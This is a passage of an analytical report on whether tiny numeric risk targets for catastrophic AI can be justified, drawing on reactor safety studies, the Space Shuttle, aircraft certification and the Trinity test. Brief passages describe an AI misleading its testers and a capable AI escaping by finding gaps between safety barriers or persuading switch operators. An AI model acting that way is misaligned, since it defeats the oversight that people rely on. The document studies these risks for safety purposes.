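0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

So the safety case supports a risk no lower than about one in 1,000, even if it claims one in a trillion. To bring the total risk down to about one in a million, the reviewers would need to be 99.999 per cent confident in the case, as a sceptic would to dismiss a 10 per cent estimate of extinction.

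The next table shows the total risk for a safety case that claims one in a million, under different assumptions about flaws.

| Chance that the case is flawed | 10% risk if flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 0.01% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 900,000 |

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. In one statistical model, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received the scrutiny that top journals get. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. If a calculation has 30 steps and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error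 is about 0.3 per cent.

Mistakes can occur in the background theory, in the model that applies it, or in the calculation. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The designers understood the physics well and knew how high the stakes were. The theory of how advanced AI systems behave is much less mature, so 1 per cent looks like a low estimate of the chance of a serious flaw.

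Ord and colleagues developed the formula with the safety reports for particle colliders in mind. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist's spoken probability estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong.

When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument raises the overall risk estimate, because almost every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower, but only for moderate estimates.

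Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. People have described in detail how superhuman AI could cause a disaster, and few of them think that not building it is equally likely to cause the same one.

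Small probabilities aren't always suspect. Ord and colleagues mention that nobody could run a lottery without reliable probabilities below one in a million. In the formula, a flaw in the argument barely changes the answer for a lottery, because a particular ticket has a tiny chance of winning even if the drawing machine is biased. A flaw in an AI safety case matters much more if the system would be dangerous without the protections the case describes.

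The weak point of the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have little idea what value to give this term, and the result depends heavily on it. Two reviewers could agree that a safety case has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and still put the total risk at one in 1,000 and one in 500,000, because one of them thinks AI is much more dangerous by default. The formula therefore doesn't settle the dispute over P(doom), but it shows that a sceptic who accepts a one-in-a-million safety case is relying mostly on a prior belief that AI is fairly safe.

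A flaw in the safety case may also be evidence that the AI is dangerous. The case might be wrong because the AI misled its testers, and an AI that does so is more likely to be dangerous than an average system with a faulty safety case.

### Several arguments instead of one

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a low estimate with several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk in that case is 10 per cent, it adds one in 100,000 to the total risk. A third such argument reduces this contribution to one in ten million, which is below a one-in-a-million target.

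As with OpenAI's layers of protection, combining safety arguments loses most of its benefit when they share a weak point. Many safety arguments for AI would assume that a model's behaviour in tests shows how it will behave elsewhere, and adding more arguments that rely on this assumption doesn't reduce the risk that it is wrong.

A separate team can also repeat the calculations, and Ord and colleagues suggest appointing a team of critics to argue that the danger is real. Both steps help catch mistakes that one group would miss, but they are less effective at exposing problems with assumptions that everyone in the field accepts.

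### Independent barriers

Engineers can apply the same idea to the system itself. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written versions of a program that vote on every output. The system fails only when at least two versions are wrong about the same input. If each version is wrong on one input in a million and the errors are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Moderate testing of each version would then seem to justify an extremely low failure probability for the whole system.

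In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared every output with that of a trusted program.

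Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie in a straight line in two different orders.

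Separating the programmers didn't prevent shared faults. Those that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. The best explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make mistakes on the same parts. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had said from the start that the result came from one small problem, and that it showed voting can be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

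A recent repetition with AI programmers supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies and collected 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake, whichever company's model had written them. They used the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

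Voting still cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a set could usually outvote, but voting couldn't remove the shared mistake. If the programs had failed independently, the average set of three would have failed less than once, a reduction of more than a thousandfold instead of about threefold.

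Software engineers broadly agree that several versions of a program can be expected to be more reliable than one, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence of this in *Modelling software design diversity*. A large gain is harder to prove. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they might claim about three failures in ten billion hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. To show that joint failures happen less than once in a billion hours, they would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

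Barriers of very different kinds are less likely to share faults. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had been tested. A plant that needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. *Design for Validation* proposes a similar approach for aircraft, in which engineers design systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

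An AI developer could follow these examples with a simple physical cut-off switch, which engineers could test 30,000 times to support a failure probability of one in 10,000. Adding a software barrier that fails once in 100 attempts would reduce the combined risk to one in a million per attempt, provided that the two fail independently. That condition is harder to meet for AI than for a reactor because, unlike a mechanical fault, a capable AI that wanted to escape could look for a gap between the two safety systems or persuade the people who operate the switch not to use it.

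### Formal proof

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, including those no tester would try. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain mistakes, although better techniques should make these rarer, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its environment, which may not match reality. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any.

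A proof can remove calculation errors from a safety argument, but not errors in its theory or model. Suppose an argument has a 0.3 per cent chance of resting on an inadequate theory, a 0.6 per cent chance of using an inadequate model and a 0.1 per cent chance of a calculation error, which together give about a 1 per cent chance of a flaw. A perfect proof would reduce the chance of a flaw only to 0.9 per cent, and a total risk of one in 1,000 only to about nine in 10,000.

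Proofs are more useful for narrow properties. One of Littlewood and Strigini's examples is a proof that a program produces a certain output only if two modules agree. An AI developer might similarly prove that the software controlling a model's network connection never opens it without approval from two people, which would rule out one route to disaster. But nobody can yet formally specify "does not cause a catastrophe", so nobody can prove the claim that a numeric target concerns.

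### Confidence that the system never fails

Some Bayesian methods give credit for evidence other than testing while assuming the worst about everything else, and for this reason engineers call them conservative. Suppose a developer has good grounds, from proofs and design reviews, to be 90 per cent sure that a system never fails in the way that matters. The developer doesn't know what the failure rate would be otherwise. A high rate would almost certainly have shown up in testing, and a very low rate would do little harm. After *n* clean trials, the most damaging possibility is a rate of about 1/*n*, which has a 37 per cent chance of producing a clean record. Assuming that rate, the expected failure probability is

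(0.1 × 0.37 × 1/*n*) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.04/*n*

A developer who was 90 per cent sure that the system never fails could claim an average risk of one in a million after about 39,000 trials without a failure. At 99 per cent, about 3,700 trials would be enough. A developer who started with no idea of the failure rate would need about a million.

This 25- to 270-fold reduction is larger than the others, but it comes entirely from the starting confidence. Before any testing, the same cautious assumption allows a risk of up to 10 per cent, because the system might always fail if the developer's 90 per cent confidence is misplaced. The method also needs independent and representative trials, so it doesn't help with situations that the tests left out. And 90 per cent confidence that a general-purpose AI will never cause a catastrophe is close to the conclusion the safety case is supposed to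 establish.

### Credit from earlier systems

Developers could try to get that confidence from their history. If a company's methods have produced *n* safe systems out of *n*, and an assessor had no earlier opinion of the methods, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will be safe at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes with no failures give the next system an 11/12 chance of success, or about an 8 per cent chance of failure. To get the chance of failure below one in 100,000, a company would need about 100,000 successful systems. The rule also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

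Even a good record for a single product can end abruptly. The American telephone network's switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Combining a good history with clean testing gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement is "not dramatic", because the history is too weak to provide a strong prior belief. Engineers gain more confidence by changing one part of a trusted design at a time, testing that part, and leaving the new version in service long enough to build up its own record. This can work if the parts interact in simple ways that engineers understand.

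An AI developer could borrow the practice by increasing a model's abilities gradually and waiting between steps to see whether new abilities bring new kinds of failure. But the most important step is the one to a system that could cause a catastrophe, and the safe record of weaker systems that could not cause one is poor evidence about that step.

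## What numeric targets did for reactors, the Space Shuttle and aircraft

Engineers can't confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing, but governments and companies have relied on rates about that low for half a century. Reactors, the Space Shuttle and airliners have since had enough accidents to compare with those rates.

### A probability for an accident that had never happened

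In 1957 a US government laboratory calculated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Its sponsor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), polled experts, who put the probability at roughly one in a million per reactor-year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the AEC admitted no one would "ever know the exact magnitude of this low probability".

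The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Until the late 1960s engineers lacked the data and methods to show this, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a study that involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1975), usually called by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear plants. A PRA lists the sequences of events that lead to a failure and combines the probabilities of their steps.

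Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. Nobody had data on meltdowns, but engineers did have data on pumps and valves. With invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

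1. A large cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years.
2. Emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail, or if a valve that they share sticks. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts, so both fail together once in 10,000 if they are independent. The valve also sticks once in 10,000 attempts. The system therefore fails about twice in 10,000 attempts.
3. The yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is 0.001 × 0.0002, or one in five million.
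4. If the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material one time in ten, the chance of a large release is one in 50 million.

Now suppose a maintenance error disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts. Emergency cooling then fails 12 times in 10,000, and a meltdown becomes six times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Such failures can make up most of the total risk, and there are few records for estimating how often they happen.

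Rasmussen's team screened thousands of accident sequences and put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. It expected the most likely kind of core melt to kill nobody outside the plant, and it put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people at one in 100 million per reactor-year. The summary compared this with the chance of a meteorite killing as many people.

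WASH-1400, the NRC study, acknowledged that its team could not prove it had covered every accident sequence, though the team thought a serious omission unlikely. It also acknowledged that earlier uses of these methods had generally produced failure estimates "so small as to contradict common experience". The study left the rest of society to decide how much risk was acceptable, so it provided a risk estimate with no target to compare it with.

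### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After complaints from critics and Congress, the NRC appointed a seven-member review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed fault and event trees but rejected the precision that Rasmussen's team had claimed.

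Lewis and colleagues found that the team had probably overstated the risk by adopting regulators' cautious assumptions and by giving no credit to operators who improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. It had probably also understated the risk by missing some sequences and treating common-cause failures inadequately. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which errors were larger, so they couldn't say whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the range of uncertainty should have been much wider. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that nobody could measure whether they were.

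One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that a PRA could ever give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. By 1978 large commercial reactors in the US had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. Under the 3/*n* rule, that record supported an upper limit of about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only calculation supported the difference.

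Defenders of the study disputed the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* found that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high, and at most four times too low. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, a concession to Lewis's main point. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, accepted only that the error bounds were "perhaps understated", according to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981).

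The NRC sided with Lewis. In a statement its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It told its staff they could still use PRA to compare accident sequences or alternative designs.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident combined an unplanned shutdown, a small coolant leak and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to the total risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not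 reflect this finding.

The study's ranking of dangers therefore proved more useful than its total. By 1978 the ranking had led operators to fix a check valve problem that was the largest single contributor to the chance of a meltdown in one type of reactor. But a ranking can still miss a danger, and Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

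### How many meltdowns to count

US power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years when the accident happened. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one by then was 2 per cent. At the top of the study's stated range, one in 4,000, it was about 10 per cent. If the estimate was 12 times too high, as Science Applications thought most likely, the chance was about one in 600. One accident is weak evidence, but it counts much more heavily against Science Applications' correction than against the original estimate.

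Two more accidents have since melted the cores of commercial power reactors. One reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and three melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 after a tsunami flooded their emergency power supplies. The next table compares several ways of counting with the estimate of one in 20,000, using approximate totals for operating experience.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
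|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors worldwide, to 2011 | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
| Accidents worldwide, to 2011 | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| Accidents worldwide, to now | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents in the US, to now | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

Critics of the nuclear industry tend to count five melted reactors, which is the right number for estimating how often a reactor melts. But the 0.1 per cent in the top row is calculated as if the five meltdowns were independent, and one wave caused three of them. Defenders often leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design that had no Western-style containment building and that WASH-1400 never covered. Ending the count just after an accident also gives a higher rate. Engineers changed reactors after each accident, so the old rate may overstate today's risk.

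The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the record rules out the industry's own estimates with very high confidence, even after allowing for differences between periods and regions. His argument is convincing for the lowest estimates. If the world's reactors had a true average rate of one meltdown in 100,000 reactor-years, there would have been about a 0.1 per cent chance of three accidents in 20,000. But the record doesn't refute WASH-1400. After more than half a century of commercial nuclear power, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are still statistically compatible with any true rate between about one in 32,000 and one in 2,300, which is more than a tenfold range.

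The Fukushima accident was the kind of common-cause failure that Lewis's group had worried about. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could rise far above the plant's defences, and postponed building better ones. A better PRA might have strengthened the case for a sea wall, but TEPCO already had the most important number, the possible height of a tsunami.

### The US safety goals

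Several people had proposed numeric targets for reactors before Three Mile Island. In 1973, for example, AEC staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years. Shortly after the accident, the NRC's outside advisory committee on reactor safety recommended adopting such targets, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

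In their 1980 proposal, the advisers set the goal for large-scale fuel melting at one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a target they thought evidence could support. They doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that the frequency was much lower, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events could cause multiple failures. They therefore relied on the containment building for further protection and set a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release.

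The NRC adopted one in 10,000 as a trial objective in 1983. It dropped the figure from its final policy in 1986 but kept the general aim of preventing severe damage to reactor cores. The final policy instead limits the risk of death that reactors add for people nearby. The added risk of cancer death within ten miles, and of sudden death within a mile, may each be at most 0.1 per cent of the existing risk. Accidents killed about one American in 1,600 a year when Rasmussen's team did its work, and at that rate the sudden-death limit is about one in 1.6 million a year. The team estimated the risk to a neighbour at one in five billion. Even if that estimate was 1,000 times too low, reactors would have met the goal.

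Much of that margin comes from measuring harm in deaths. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people to evacuate, but radiation killed few or none of them. A plant can therefore meet a target for deaths while exposing its neighbours to a substantial risk of losing their homes.

It is hard to show that the goals changed many decisions. During the trial period, NRC staff compared a few earlier decisions with the goals and found the decisions generally consistent, though the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The policy was not a regulation and couldn't be the only basis for licensing a plant. According to the NRC, it mainly influenced the guidelines that staff use to decide whether existing plants need improvements. NRC staff now combine probabilities with engineering judgement.

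The advisers also noticed how much the goals depended on PRA. In 1987 they listed poor data, incomplete analysis and imperfect understanding of the physics as reasons why nobody could calculate risk precisely. They still believed that staff and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and PRA than without them. That opinion was informed, but it came from the people who proposed the goals. The targets they recommended that year were also inconsistent. A plant with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a core melt and a one-in-ten chance of a large release after a melt would have a one-in-100,000 chance of a large release each year, ten times their separate limit of one in a million.

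### One in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle

In the 1960s, General Electric calculated that NASA had a less than 5 per cent chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them home safely, according to Bell and Esch's 1989 article in IEEE Spectrum. NASA's leaders feared that such numbers would damage the programme, and the agency turned to qualitative methods that listed possible failures without adding up their probabilities. Six of the seven missions that then set out to land on the Moon succeeded, which would have been almost impossible if the calculation had been right. NASA had good reason to distrust the estimate, though its leaders also had an interest in not publishing it.

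NASA nonetheless continued to state probabilities. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

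Feynman compared the managers' figure with the record of other rockets. The range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might get the rate below one in 100. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no people and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

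He did a similar calculation for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gave a failure probability of one in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems engineers already knew about. The manufacturer's engineers put the total probability of failure at one in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at one in 300, and NASA's managers at one in 100,000.

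The shuttle's record before Challenger could not have settled the disagreement. If the true risk was one in 100 per flight, there was still a 79 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of at least two losses was 39 per cent if the risk was one in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it was one in 100,000.

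Feynman was just as worried about the rules for approving a flight. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a third of a seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Feynman compared NASA's reliance on previous successes to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

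NASA also loosened its standards for the engines. At first, it required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the time it wanted to approve. It later applied the rule to separate parts. When turbine blades started to crack, it allowed them to run for as long as the earliest known crack had taken to appear, which removed the factor of two. Finally, it counted only broken blades as failures, not cracked ones. Feynman argued that engineers couldn't work fast enough to meet both the original standards and the launch schedule, so people altered the standards, often with arguments that seemed logical.

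### Would no number have been better?

Feynman thought the most serious effect of the one in 100,000 figure was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly in the shuttle as if it were an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among those who died in the Challenger accident. He suggested that managers may have given the figure to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

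NASA would have faced the same schedule and funding pressure without any number, though. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in the cold, without putting a probability on the danger, and their managers overruled them. The seals had also been damaged repeatedly on earlier flights. NASA would probably have treated these warning signs the same way if no manager had ever cited a risk of one in 100,000.

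The number also made the disagreement obvious. If managers had called the shuttle "very safe" and engineers had called it "fairly safe", an outsider might not have noticed a conflict. A thousandfold difference needed an explanation, and Feynman could test each side against the record of other rockets. So the better remedy was to make the managers show their working to someone outside the chain of command. NASA moved in that direction after the accident by adopting PRA for the shuttle. By the end of the programme, it had estimated a risk of about one in 90 for a late flight and roughly one in ten for the earliest ones.

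NASA's figure of one in 100,000 was a wishful estimate, but a numeric target didn't cause it, because nobody there was comparing it with a stated limit. A target adds a further temptation, because a small change in an estimate can turn a failure into a pass. In the invented reactor example, the common-cause failure raised the estimated chance of a meltdown to 1.2 in a million, so an operator with a limit of one in a million would fail. If its analysts assumed that one maintenance error disables both pumps once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, the estimate would fall to 0.7 in a million and the operator would pass. Inspectors would have little data to challenge the change.

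People can also present a number misleadingly. Some AEC officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and the NRC later said the study's summary had "an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". Lewis told the NRC that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it shouldn't have been attached to the report.

### One in a billion for aircraft

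Aviation regulators derived their limit from past accidents. European guidance on the rule explains the reasoning in three steps:

1. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours.
2. About a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives one in ten million.
3. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing the risk equally gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

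The limit therefore requires new aircraft to be no worse than old ones, and it starts from a measured rate. The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that the calculations do not explain why flying is so safe. As Littlewood, Butler and others showed, tests cannot establish such low failure rates. In Downer's account, engineers learn how reliable airliners are from long service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so experience with one model remains relevant to the next. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for millions of hours a year, and investigators study each crash closely enough for engineers to correct the cause. He thinks reactors can't reach the same level of proven safety this way, because there are too few of them,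 they vary too much, and society can't tolerate the many accidents engineers would need to learn from.

Accident figures fit his account. If the world's jet airliners fly about 60 million hours a year and each has 100 possible catastrophic failures, all exactly as likely as the rule allows, system failures would cause six disasters a year. Many recent years have had fewer fatal jet crashes than that from all causes. So the aircraft are safer than the rule requires, and something besides the rule must be responsible. The rule may still prevent crashes, even if nobody can verify the figure, because an engineer who has to show that a failure is a one-in-a-billion event usually has to add a second or third independent system. The industry has used the calculations and the slow design changes together, so the accident record doesn't show how much each contributed.

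### The 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when the calculation starts from the wrong hazard category. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor signals triggered MCAS repeatedly, the pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

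Aviation rules assign each possible failure to a category according to its effects, and the category determines the probability limit.

| Category | Maximum probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. American accident investigators later found that Boeing hadn't tested this assumption with the many other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. If Boeing had chosen "catastrophic", the limit on its probability would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the rule against single failures would have excluded a design that depended on one sensor.

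The two crashes happened within fewer than two million flight-hours, so the observed rate was at least 1,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The mistake was a judgement about how pilots behave, so the crashes could have happened without any arithmetic error. Boeing also had reasons to play down the software. A congressional investigation published 2013 notes in which employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training.

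A numeric risk estimate also failed to prevent the second crash. After the first, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that analysis. The estimate was accurate enough to justify grounding the aircraft, but no rule required the agency to do so.

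### What AI developers could copy

Numbers were most useful for reactors when engineers had data on individual parts and used it to find weak points. AI developers can do the same for the safeguards around a model by measuring how often a monitor misses a forbidden action or a network control fails, then using a fault tree to find which safeguard matters most. They can't do it for the model itself, which has no equivalent of pumps and valves with known failure rates. Developers could therefore use fault trees to find the better of two isolation systems long before they could use them to support a total risk estimate of one in a million.

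Engineers also had time to learn from airliners, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. Competition discourages them from slowing down, just as the launch schedule put pressure on NASA to relax its original standards.

Engineers in all three industries could also learn from failures because most of humanity survived them. Three Mile Island led to the safety goals, Challenger led NASA back to PRA, and the 737 MAX crashes led Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors. AI companies have had such warnings too, including the attack on Hugging Face, and investigators can learn a lot from them. But a numeric target for extinction covers an event that nobody would survive to study. The US limit on sudden deaths also left a thousandfold margin for error, whereas many estimates of AI risk are already far above the proposed limits.

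AI companies can arrange outside reviews like Lewis's and Feynman's now. Lewis's group had a year, the cooperation of the NRC's staff, and members who disagreed with each other. Feynman could talk to engineers without their managers approving the answers. Both found that the people responsible for a technology had overstated how much they knew, and neither needed a better estimate of the total risk to show it. The reviews worked partly because Rasmussen's team and NASA's managers had written down specific figures that the reviewers could check.

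## What was calculated before experiments that might have harmed the whole world

Switching on a superhuman AI system has closer precedents than reactors and aircraft. Physicists feared that a few experiments, including the first atomic bomb test and the start-up of two particle colliders, might damage the whole world at the first attempt. Space agencies face a similar decision when a spacecraft might carry microbes to another world or bring some back to Earth.

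### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, wondered whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and other physicists did the calculations and concluded that this couldn't happen. The US exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945.

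Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, three of the project's physicists, set out the argument in a report dated 1946. They compared two rates:

1. Fusing nitrogen releases energy. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed that they react whenever they come close enough to touch, and that every reaction releases as much energy as the most dangerous one.
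2. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which passes through the surrounding air without heating it much.

The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Even with their pessimistic assumptions, it never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at around 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to completely fission roughly a million kilograms of material. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the surrounding light, which makes a chain reaction even harder to sustain.

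This argument gives a margin, not a probability. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the three physicists offered no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. But they conceded a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work.

### Compton's three in a million

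The probability that people now associate with Trinity comes from a magazine feature published 14 years later. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped if calculation had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporise the Earth. She added that the calculated figure was slightly lower. If her account is right, Compton had a numeric target, and the estimated risk only just met it.

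No calculation behind Compton's figure has come to light. When a professor of radiation physics cited the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that atmospheric ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the three-in-a-million figure, because Compton never corrected Buck. If he did, the figure is better evidence of the risk he would accept than of the actual risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any chance. Germany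 had already surrendered two months before the test.

Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* also misquotes the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's. Because there is no calculation to check it against, readers can catch this error only by finding Buck's original article. The number is still cited, and the physicist Max Tegmark has named a proposed measure of AI risk after Compton.

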